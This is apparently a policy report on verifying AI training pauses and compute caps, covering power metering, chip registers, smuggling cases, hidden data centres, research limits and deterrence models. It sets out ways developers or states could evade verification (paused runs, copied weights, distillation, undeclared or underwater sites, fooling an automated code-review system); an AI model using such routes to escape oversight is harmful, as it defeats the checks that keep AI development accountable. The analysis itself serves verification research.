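How well these methods would work depends on what the developer claims. The easiest claim to check is that no large training run is taking place at a site, particularly if the site does only inference. At such a site, any sustained pooling of gradients would be a violation, so the verifier would not have to measure its size. Limits on the network links would prevent most of this pooling, and a power meter would probably reveal the rest. Outsiders could then check compliance with a ban on new frontier runs, at least at declared sites.

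Few frontier developers have sites like that, because they use the same chips to serve customers and to do research, which involves a lot of smaller training runs. An alarm triggered by any training would have sounded constantly during Anthropic's delay from November to January. Developers would have to set aside some buildings for inference and accept slow links there, and the verifier would still need job records or people on site at the research buildings. Anthropic would also have needed permission from the companies whose data centres it rents.

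A run paused midway is about as easy to check on any given day as one that has not begun, but each check gives assurance for less time. Training with as much compute as Grok 4 used would take about 175 days on a hundred thousand chips. If a developer stops after 140 days and saves the weights, it can finish in 35 days whenever it chooses, while a developer that has not begun would need all 175. Shavit's scheme aims to catch a run within a month of its end, which is too late to stop the paused run from finishing. Continuous power monitoring suits a pause better because it caught most disguised runs within a day in the simulations.

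Saved weights are also easy to copy. The weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 take up little more than a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. A verifier could record a hash of the weights on the day of the pause and check later that the copy on site had not changed, but could not prove that no other copy existed. For the same reason, it would be practically impossible to confirm that a developer had destroyed a half-trained model.

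Pauses in RL are even harder to detect, and most of the 2026 experiments did not test RL. During OpenAI's two-week pause in August, a power meter might have registered some change, but it could not have shown which models the remaining work was for. Records and interviews would have been better evidence.

A cap on the size of a run is the hardest of the three claims to check, because the verifier has to measure an amount. Measuring it would be fairly easy if the developer were honest. If the verifier can count the chips and time the run, the main uncertainty is utilisation. A run on 100,000 chips for 90 days at 30% to 50% utilisation uses 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a much narrower range than the almost sevenfold one an outsider faces. Most of the difficulty is in showing that the company's other chips contributed nothing.

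In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much extra computation a power meter could miss. The amount is large because the energy a chip uses for each operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them, and the voltage. A high reading may mean that the declared work used a lot of energy per operation, or that the chip did more work than declared. On Nvidia's A100 chips, the undetected work could in the worst case reach 1.16 times everything the chip could do in the declared format. (It can exceed the full capacity because chips work faster in some formats than in others.) In practice, an operator could hide at least 0.41 times that capacity. If the verifier can also repeat the declared work under the same conditions, and the operator faces the tightest restrictions considered in the paper, the worst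 case falls to 0.059 times that capacity.

Across a fleet of 1.7 million H100s, even that best figure would leave the equivalent of about 100,000 chips at full speed unexplained, which could match Grok 4's training in about two months. This is an upper bound, and slow links between groups of chips would stop much of that capacity from working together on one model. Even so, a verifier could not rely on power readings to enforce a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP on a company of that size.

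A cap also applies to all the computation used to train a model. If a company resumes training from saved weights, the verifier has to add the new computation to the old, including any done at another site or before monitoring began. Shavit's transcripts would supply that history, but they are among the least developed of these methods. A developer that wanted to reassure its rivals soon would do better to offer to halt training at named sites than to promise to keep its runs small.

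## Hidden chips and progress without large runs

Even if inspections and meter readings show that no large training run is taking place at any of a developer's declared sites, the developer may have undeclared chips or be improving its models in ways that don't need a large run.

Hidden chips are mainly a problem when states monitor each other, since a government can build data centers in secret and order its suppliers to keep quiet. But a company that halts training in its own data centers can also rent someone else's, and a rival would have to learn of the contract to know that training had continued. Progress without large runs is a problem for every kind of observer.

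### A register of the world's AI chips

To judge whether a developer has declared all its chips, a verifier needs an independent count of how many exist and who has them. New chips are easier to count because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors at these companies' plants could record each chip as it was made and follow it through testing, packaging and sale to installation. They could then check their count against the memory makers' output.

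Chips already sold are harder to track, because a verifier has to reconstruct where they went. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe how this might work under a draft treaty led by the United States and China. They work at MIRI, which favours a halt. Governments would collect sales records from chip and server makers and require owners to declare what they have. Within 120 days, each country would list every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, including its location, serial numbers and connections, and would update the list every 90 days. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could write chips off and repair them later.

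Inspectors would check the list by counting chips on site and leaving cameras behind. Scher and Thiergart also describe chips that could report their own location. A chip would answer messages from several servers around the world, and the delay in each answer would put an upper limit on the chip's distance from that server. An attacker who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers, so this method needs better protection against tampering.

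### What a 2% error could hide

A verifier finds undeclared chips by subtracting the chips that inspectors have counted from the chips that factories have made. A small percentage error in the total can therefore hide a lot of chips. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips and the register is accurate to within 2%, so that 200,000 chips may be missing. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, in 90 days they could perform

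200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is more than Grok 4 used. Koopmanschap and Barten report a stock about twice as large, at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. A 2% error in that figure would be about 400,000 chips, enough for 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the same percentage error leaves more computing power unaccounted for every year.

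To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, a verifier would have to account for all but about 32,000 chips, or 0.16% of that stock. If the cheater could wait nine months, the verifier would have to account for all but about 11,000 chips, or 0.05%.

Public estimates are much less accurate than that. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two, and the totals do not subtract retired chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI discovered that it had in effect counted some of Oracle's chips twice. According to its *Changelog* (2026), the correction lowered the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. If a treaty register had contained the same mistake, inspectors could have spent months looking for chips that did not exist, and a suspicious government might have concluded that its rival was hiding them.

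A register based on serial numbers and inspections should be far more accurate than estimates based on sales, but nobody has built one on this scale, so its accuracy is unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten looked at the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of them to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but about a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The true figure is probably much lower, because many of those chips must be spread among small owners or sitting broken in storage.

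Large clusters are the most urgent to find, because they could complete a forbidden run soonest. The draft agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and it sets deadlines for finding clusters of each size:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
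| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

(These times assume faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation.) Except for the largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time the cluster could reach the limit, or slightly before. The schedule is ambitious. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think those below 100 may be quite difficult. They suggest interviewing the technicians who install cooling systems, and visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has turned it into a data centre, since smelters use similar amounts of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that inspectors should check declared data centres for hidden rooms.

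### Chips that smugglers have already moved

The United States restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and smuggling shows how chips can go missing from the records. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate was 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock. If one developer had all 660,000 in one place, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about three weeks.

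The buyers seem to be scattered, though. The American think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although CNAS warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable.

Smugglers have also allegedly fooled auditors. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro and two others with conspiring to send servers to China. Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that they allegedly used a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers and sent at least $510 million worth on to China. At the draft agreement's price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $510 million would buy roughly 16,000 of them. The FBI said the defendants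 had staged fake equipment to pass audits. An inspector would therefore have to check serial numbers and run workloads on the chips, rather than just count server cases.

In another case, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of a California technology company's owner over more than $300 million of servers.

Customs records can reveal a smuggling route when one country's recorded imports don't match the other's recorded exports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such a gap can have innocent causes, such as officials classifying the same goods differently, but investigators can use it to decide where to look.

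The people who smuggled these chips broke American law, not a treaty that China had signed. The Chinese police could find many of the chips if their government wanted to comply with a treaty, but if it wanted to cheat, the chips would be especially useful because no manufacturer's records show who has them. Epoch AI's estimate also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, as American rules generally permit them to do. A register therefore has to record who uses each chip as well as who owns it. Otherwise, a developer could halt training at home and continue on rented chips in another country.

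### The chance of finding a hidden site

A search that would probably fail in any one month may still succeed over a longer period. Suppose that intelligence services have a 5% chance each month of finding a particular hidden site, and that each month's chance is independent of the others. Their chance of finding it within a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

If searchers have a 5% chance each month of finding a secret site, their chance of finding it within three months is only 14%, so a developer whose site was ready would probably finish a 90-day run before anyone found it. But large sites can take almost two years to build, and the search can start before they are finished. Over two years of building and three months of training, the searchers would have a 75% chance of finding the site.

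The calculation is too optimistic if searchers cannot find some of the sites. Suppose that half of all hidden sites have a 10% chance of discovery each month and the other half have none. The average monthly chance is still 5% at the start, but the chance of finding a given site within a year falls to 36%, and it never rises above 50% however long the search lasts.

A data center on the seabed might be almost undetectable. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under water, though only in demanding conditions. Heat would reveal such a site only in very shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones and robotic submarines offer a better chance of detection, particularly if countries agree in advance to let each other place them in likely areas. Maintenance work might also be noticeable.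 A data center in a mine would be much easier to maintain, and its construction would be easier to disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten think that 100,000 H100s would be difficult to hide anywhere, but they cannot rule it out.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons but provides for no routine inspections. It then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to do civilian medical research. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, and the Soviet Union concealed it for years.

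In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant and raised the matter publicly in 1980, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran an institute in its Biopreparat network, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

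The convention had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik, an insider, defected and told Western services the programme's scale. If they had had an independent 5% chance of discovering it each month, the chance of it staying hidden that long would have been less than 1 in 5,000. Either their monthly chance was far lower or, more probably, they kept watching from outside with methods that could not succeed.

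A secret training run would probably be harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons program was. Soviet scientists could grow their own bacteria in buildings that resembled vaccine factories, but a developer needs a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of chips from a handful of suppliers. An AI treaty would also give inspectors rights that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention did not.

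The same history includes a real halt that a rival did not believe. President Nixon publicly ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were secretly continuing until he toured their former sites in December 1991.

### How a developer could advance under a cap

Even with a perfect register, a developer's models could keep improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer held to 10²⁶ FLOP could, after two years, train a model as good as one that needs 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP today.

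The same threefold rate gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would slow progress. The largest runs have been growing about fivefold a year, so runs and methods together have improved about fifteenfold a year. A cap would remove the fivefold growth, cutting progress from about 3.9 doublings a year to about 1.6, or roughly 40% of the old pace.

Methods may be improving faster now, judging by METR's autumn study of Anthropic. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips account for part of that fall, so the range isn't directly comparable with the threefold figure. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the network design that almost all language models now use, alone brought about as much progress as two ordinary years.

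A cap on the size of training runs might slow the search for better methods. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and that the benefit of several of the most important advances changes with scale. A developer barred from running large tests will therefore have more trouble telling which ideas are good. Nobody has publicly established how much this matters.

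Small experiments can still achieve a lot. Scher cites an analysis of the technical advances behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these advances with computing power equivalent to fewer than eight H100s. An inspector looking for frontier training runs would have no reason to notice experiments of that size.

Developers could also make progress by using RL on an existing model, which a cap on new models might not cover. The draft agreement sets a separate, lower limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded its 10²⁴ FLOP limit for new models, and many of them were free for anyone to download, so those could not be withdrawn under a treaty.

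A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The stronger model answers a large number of questions, and the weaker one learns to produce similar answers without repeating the expensive training behind them. In January 2025 DeepSeek improved six smaller models using about 800,000 examples, most of which came from its R1 model. If each example had 5,000 tokens, training a model with 70 billion parameters on them once would take

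6 × 70 billion × 4 billion ≈ 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP

R1 itself took about 4 × 10²⁴, more than 2,000 times as much. A developer that has halted its own runs could use a competitor's model as the teacher if it had enough access to that model's answers. It would then benefit from the competitor's large run while truthfully reporting that it had no large runs of its own.

The last way is to use existing models for research. They can propose ideas, write code and analyse results using only inference, which a halt on training would permit. Inference capacity is also growing faster than chip counts suggest. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips also have better memory and connections.

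Better training methods also make hidden chips more dangerous. If 32,000 hidden chips could train a worrying model in 90 days now, about 3,600 could do it in the same time two years from now, if methods improve threefold each year. A site with so few chips would be much too small for analysts to reliably pick out in satellite photographs.

### Twenty-eight ways to check limits on research

If governments wanted to prevent this kind of progress, they would have to limit research itself and find some way of checking. Scher's paper lists 28 candidate mechanisms, without settling which research a treaty should ban. They fall into four groups:

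| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Somebody has to talk or leave a trace |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, signed statements from staff | Researchers may do the banned work elsewhere |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, monitoring of what models are asked to do | The checks miss undeclared chips, and most need further development |
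| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Protection of weights, algorithms and data from theft | These prevent violations but do not detect them |

Governments could use four of the mechanisms with little preparation: whistleblowers, interviews, traditional intelligence gathering, and signed statements from staff. The statements would come regularly from at least five or so employees in different parts of a company, who would say that nobody there was doing or planning banned research. Scher expects them to be useless against a highly competent adversary, because a company determined to cheat could find five people willing to lie. They would still make it harder for managers to claim later that they hadn't known about the research.

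Whistleblowers are the more promising of these, and Pasechnik's case helps explain why Scher ranks them first for detecting secret projects. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme for AI might also need to offer asylum to an informant's family.

Short-notice inspections have a weaker record. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected country may not refuse. No country has used this right. Inspectors might not find much if the banned research was done by a few people with a small cluster.

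For declared companies, Scher prefers automated checks. An AI system would read all the company's code and experiment records and report to inspectors only whether it found a violation, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would need to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Small experiments and AI systems working on undeclared chips are the hardest kinds of research to observe. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. A government could keep track of many human researchers, because they have colleagues, salaries and careers, and perhaps only tens of thousands of people have the right skills. But AI systems are easy to copy, and once they can do the research without human experts, a violator needs only the chips and a copy of a good enough model. New training data would also be hard to police, because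 existing techniques for proving what data a model learned from are not ready for use.

Secret researchers might still expose themselves when they try to scale up. An idea tested on eight chips is most useful in a large run, and under a treaty the largest clusters would have inspectors. If the inspectors reviewed the code for every large run, they could ask where an unfamiliar method came from. This would not help if the researchers also had a large hidden site, so limits on research depend on a good chip register.

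Making frontier research a crime might achieve more than detection. Scher guesses that it would cut research effort to 1–10% of its former level, as investors left and most researchers obeyed. Scher calls this estimate speculative. It depends on governments enforcing the law against their own companies, and it would not apply to a secret project that a government had ordered.

### A treaty that limits both runs and research

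The draft agreement of November 2025 combines the two kinds of limit. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Grok 4 used about 500 times the upper limit, so the agreement is far stricter than anything OpenAI or Anthropic did in 2026. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is yet worried enough to agree to it.

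Scher and colleagues argue for restricting research mainly because they think a limit on runs alone would not last. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, the largest cluster safe to leave unmonitored would shrink from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor people's own computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They also worry about another jump like the transformer, and about different approaches to AI that might never need many chips.

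The draft would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose AI. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on training spread over many small sites, because both would make a hidden run easier. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

A limit on research is much less clear than a limit on runs. Whether a run has passed 10²⁴ FLOP is a question of fact, even if it is hard to check. But a technical body would have to judge whether a project would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), and either the United States or China could veto its decision. Schelling expected rivals to interpret this kind of rule differently. The draft partly avoids the problem for runs above 10²² FLOP by allowing only methods on an approved list, so that inspectors need not decide how dangerous a new method is,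 but it has no such list for small experiments.

The draft also assumes that people do most of the research. It proposes interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in the riskiest organisations, but none of this would detect AI systems doing research on their own. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI development much through ordinary use. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. The draft says that once a model can automate a substantial part of AI research, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive checks.

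## How reliable detection must be for mutual restraint

Inspections and chip registers will not reveal every secret training run, so a developer that wants to hold back alongside its rivals has to decide how much uncertainty it can accept. It may not need to be nearly certain of catching a violation, because even a modest chance of getting caught may deter a company that weighs this risk against what it would gain by cheating. But that chance has to last as long as the pause does, and the company's rivals have to respond sensibly to alarms, many of which will be false.

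### Anthropic's conditional pledge

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers had systems for checking that others around the world had really stopped or slowed, and if others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. It thought a pause by only one company would achieve much less, because that would mainly change who was in the lead.

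The wording leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion, because the company stated an expectation rather than a promise and did not say who counts as near the frontier. It did say that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries, so a halt by OpenAI and Google DeepMind would not be enough if Chinese developers continued. A month earlier, Anthropic had argued that democracies must lead authoritarian governments in AI. A Chinese official who read both documents could reasonably suspect that Anthropic would accept only a pause that kept Chinese developers behind.

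Taken literally, the condition is also very demanding. Anthropic wanted systems that would prevent a bad actor from using the pause to secretly get ahead, and no method yet proposed could rule out a hidden site. If the condition requires only that cheating not be worth the risk, more ordinary evidence might satisfy it: job logs and power readings from declared sites, a fairly accurate count of chips, and people inside each company who report every few weeks that no large run has begun.

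Why a developer stopped matters less for mutual restraint than for explaining a missing model. If OpenAI had stopped because it was short of chips, Anthropic could still pause safely until the shortage ended, but it would need to know when that happened.

Anthropic added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied how such an agreement might end and found that none of the arms control and environmental treaties surveyed specifies the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. An end condition tied to the level of danger, such as expert agreement that alignment is solved, is hard to check, while a fixed date is easy to check but may arrive when the danger is as great as ever. Finke recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for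 relaxing the limits. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

### The odds that make cheating a bad bet

Suppose that a company would gain *G* from a secret training run that nobody noticed, and would lose *L* if others caught it. The loss might include contracts, a fine, and the head start that rivals get when they resume training. If the probability of detection is *p*, the company can expect to gain

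(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

The run's expected value is negative when *p* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, the threshold is 10/40, or 25%.

Searchers need a one-in-four chance of detecting the run before the company benefits from it. With the 5% monthly chance assumed earlier, they would fall short during a 90-day run. They would need about 9% a month, unless they could also search while the company was building the site.

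The required chance of detection also rises with the value of cheating. A government that thought a secret lead in AI was worth 90 rather than 10 would need to face a 75% chance of detection rather than 25%. Detection also deters only if somebody acts on it. If the cheater thinks its rivals would respond to half the violations they discovered, the required 25% becomes 50%. Outsiders don't know how a competitor values any of this, so they would be wise to aim well above the figure they calculate.

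Deterrence also doesn't protect against a rival that cheats anyway. With a 25% chance of detection, a company that cheats will go undetected three times out of four.

Some rivals may hold back without being deterred, as long as they trust each other to do the same. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Suppose a company assigns a value of 10 to both companies pausing, 8 to training while its rival pauses, 4 to both training, and 0 to pausing while its rival trains. It should then pause if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival is pausing too. Northgate should therefore keep training while it is only 31% sure that Calder is holding back, and pause once a clean inspection raises that to 81%.

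### False alarms

An instrument that catches more violations usually raises more false alarms as well. If a monitoring system wrongly accuses a compliant developer in 3% of months, the chance of a whole year without a false alarm is

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

That rate is plausible. The false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day in Kimpson and colleagues' simulations of power metering comes to about 3% a month for one site, or about seven false alarms a year for a developer with 20 sites.

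If rivals punish every alarm, false alarms also weaken the incentive to comply. An honest developer then has a 31% chance over the year of suffering the penalty for nothing. Writing *f* for that chance, the threshold becomes

*p* > (*G* + *f* × *L*) / (*G* + *L*)

With the same gain of 10 and loss of 30, the required detection rate rises from 25% to about 48%.

Waiting for a second alarm makes the evidence stronger but makes a real run less likely to be caught. Suppose a monitor has a 30% chance each month of detecting a secret run, and its operators think there is a 5% chance that one is under way. After a single alarm, the chance that the run is real is only about one in three. After alarms in two consecutive months, it is about 84% if the errors are independent. But a three-month run has a 66% chance of setting off at least one alarm and only a 15% chance of setting off two in a row, which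 is too low to deter a cheat who faces the 25% threshold.

It would be better to treat the first alarm as a reason to look more closely. An inspector who can visit within days and read the job logs could clear up most false alarms before anyone retaliates. More sensitive instruments raise more false alarms, so a pause that uses them depends more on having inspectors available.

### Downs and Rocke on responding to doubtful evidence

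In *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* (1990), the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke studied Schelling's problem of bargaining without words between rivals who cannot see each other's weapons programmes clearly. A state that retaliates in kind for every apparent violation will sometimes retaliate for one that never happened, and its rival will then respond to a real provocation. Downs and Rocke concluded that states in this position need a strategy that allows for their own mistakes.

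An example constructed for this report shows how much ignoring some apparent violations can matter. Two developers decide each month whether to train, and each copies what it thinks the other did the month before. They notice every real violation but mistake restraint for a violation 3% of the time. The first mistake sets off a retaliation, which provokes another, and the rule never returns them to a mutual pause. If each developer instead ignores each apparent violation with probability one-third, the cycles of retaliation eventually end, and in the long run both developers hold back in about 89% of months.

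Forgiveness makes cheating more attractive, because some violations go unpunished. If one in three violations is ignored, the 25% threshold rises to 37.5%. Real developers can't switch a frontier run on and off every month, so a mistaken retaliation could last half a year. They would do better to ask for an explanation, demand an extra inspection, or get a run ready without starting it. These milder responses give the accused developer time to clear itself, and the accuser loses only a small part of its lead.

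### Gan's model of a pause that runs out

A detection rate that is high enough at the start of a pause may later be too low. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead in AI. Gan assumes that both stop improving their AI models but keep installing chips, so that each country's computing power doubles every six months.

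The follower can therefore catch up faster by cheating later in the pause, even though its models haven't improved. If it starts cheating after two years, it has 16 times as much computing power as it had at the beginning, which in the model makes its research four times as fast, and the gap it has to close is no bigger. A secret programme would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. The leader has that long to discover the programme and restart its own.

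A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a successful breakout and 1 for a race. A country that cheats successfully therefore gains 0.7 over continued restraint, and one that is caught loses 1.5. The simple threshold gives a required detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or 32%, which matches Gan's. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains by avoiding a race. With these payoffs, the cost of deterring cheating reaches that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. After that, both countries could technically still deter cheating, but they would rather race.

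Gan then varies the assumptions:

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
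| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never holds |
| The countries have equal models and computing power, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause less dangerous. Gan assumes that it cuts the risk of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, which gives both countries more to lose if the agreement breaks down. Plan A, the AI Futures Project proposal that Gan set out to test, involves a five-year pause, longer than any in the table.

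The dates are less precise than they look. Gan says no evidence shows how much the two countries value survival and control, and most of the other inputs are also illustrative. The result that the window shrinks is more reliable than any of the dates, because it follows from chips accumulating while models stop improving.

Several of the model's assumptions are debatable. It leaves out false alarms, which would shorten the agreement. On the other hand, it assumes that the follower's secret programme is as big as its open one would have been, though a country that had to hide its training would probably have far fewer chips and need longer to catch up. The model also treats the loss of the lead as decisive in itself, but in the main example the leader still reaches the most advanced AI first, even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the full 36-month pause.

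Under the scenario's own, much higher estimates of danger, no amount of monitoring can deter the follower from cheating at the start of the pause. A race at that point would carry an 80% chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join in, and the follower knows this. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after about six months of safety research. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

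If the problem is the accumulation of chips, an agreement could limit them. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes capping how many gigawatts of new data centres the United States and China may each build. The blog favours this cap because it is crude enough to negotiate quickly. It would also slow Gan's clock.

### What inspection gives away

Gan counts only the money and staff that monitoring requires. A country that admits inspectors may also give an enemy useful information. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main reason states so seldom limit their weapons. Monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the inspected country, and often no arrangement does both. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's fear of inspectors had some basis,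 because American intelligence used the United Nations' weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on his security services.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe single out two properties that affect how hard a technology is to control: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is integrated into a country's economy and armed forces. Inspectors who can recognise a weapon on sight need not look at much else, but if they have to examine thousands of ordinary facilities to find the forbidden ones, they will learn many secrets on the way.

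Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence falls on the easy side of Vaynman and Volpe's test, because they expect a project to build it to be quite distinct from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That might be true of a secret government project. But Anthropic and OpenAI train on the same chips that serve their customers and sell the results to businesses and governments, which is close to the worst case under the test.

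Inspectors can avoid some of the problem by reading job logs instead of code, which is enough to check a halt to all large runs. But a rival that counts a country's chips learns how much computing power the country has and where it is, and a government that expected a war might not want to share that. If the security cost were as large as the monitoring cost in Gan's main example, the total would double, and the agreement would never start.

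### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't get a rival to admit inspectors might threaten the rival's data centres instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes relying on this threat and calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Any state that made a bid for AI dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position and should make it stable.

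Sabotage lowers the detection threshold by raising the loss, *L*. If *L* rises from 30 to 90 and the gain stays at 10, a 10% chance of detection is enough. This arrangement needs no inspectors or signed agreement.

Critics mainly object that states can't reliably tell when to act, as Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A state can see chips and data centres but may miss a breakthrough in methods, so if it watches only the hardware, it could attack too late or attack the wrong thing. AI systems might do the decisive research inside an ordinary commercial building. In the Cold War, by contrast, each side would have known when missiles were on their way.

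Harsh penalties also make false alarms more harmful. A false-alarm rate of 3% a month means a 31% chance each year that a state attacks a rival that has done nothing. If the target expects that, holding back protects it less, and the 10% detection threshold rises to about 38%. However severe the punishment, the chance of detecting a real project has to be greater than the chance of attacking an innocent state. Deterrence by threat of sabotage therefore requires better evidence than an inspection agreement does, and states must gather it without inspectors.

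Katzke and Futerman consider a similar threat, that a state might risk a limited attack to stop a rival's project it sees as a danger to its survival. They draw a different conclusion from it, counting it among the reasons not to race at all.

### Amodei's September essay and the governments' replies

In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argued that researchers can learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His proposal would let companies keep training, but they would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

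Anthropic committed itself to the first of Amodei's three steps, admitting evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any later promise to slow down because evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", as The Indian Express quotes him. Taking this step first is sensible because a company loses little of its lead by admitting evaluators before there is an agreement, and the evaluators get some practice before anyone has to rely on the evidence.

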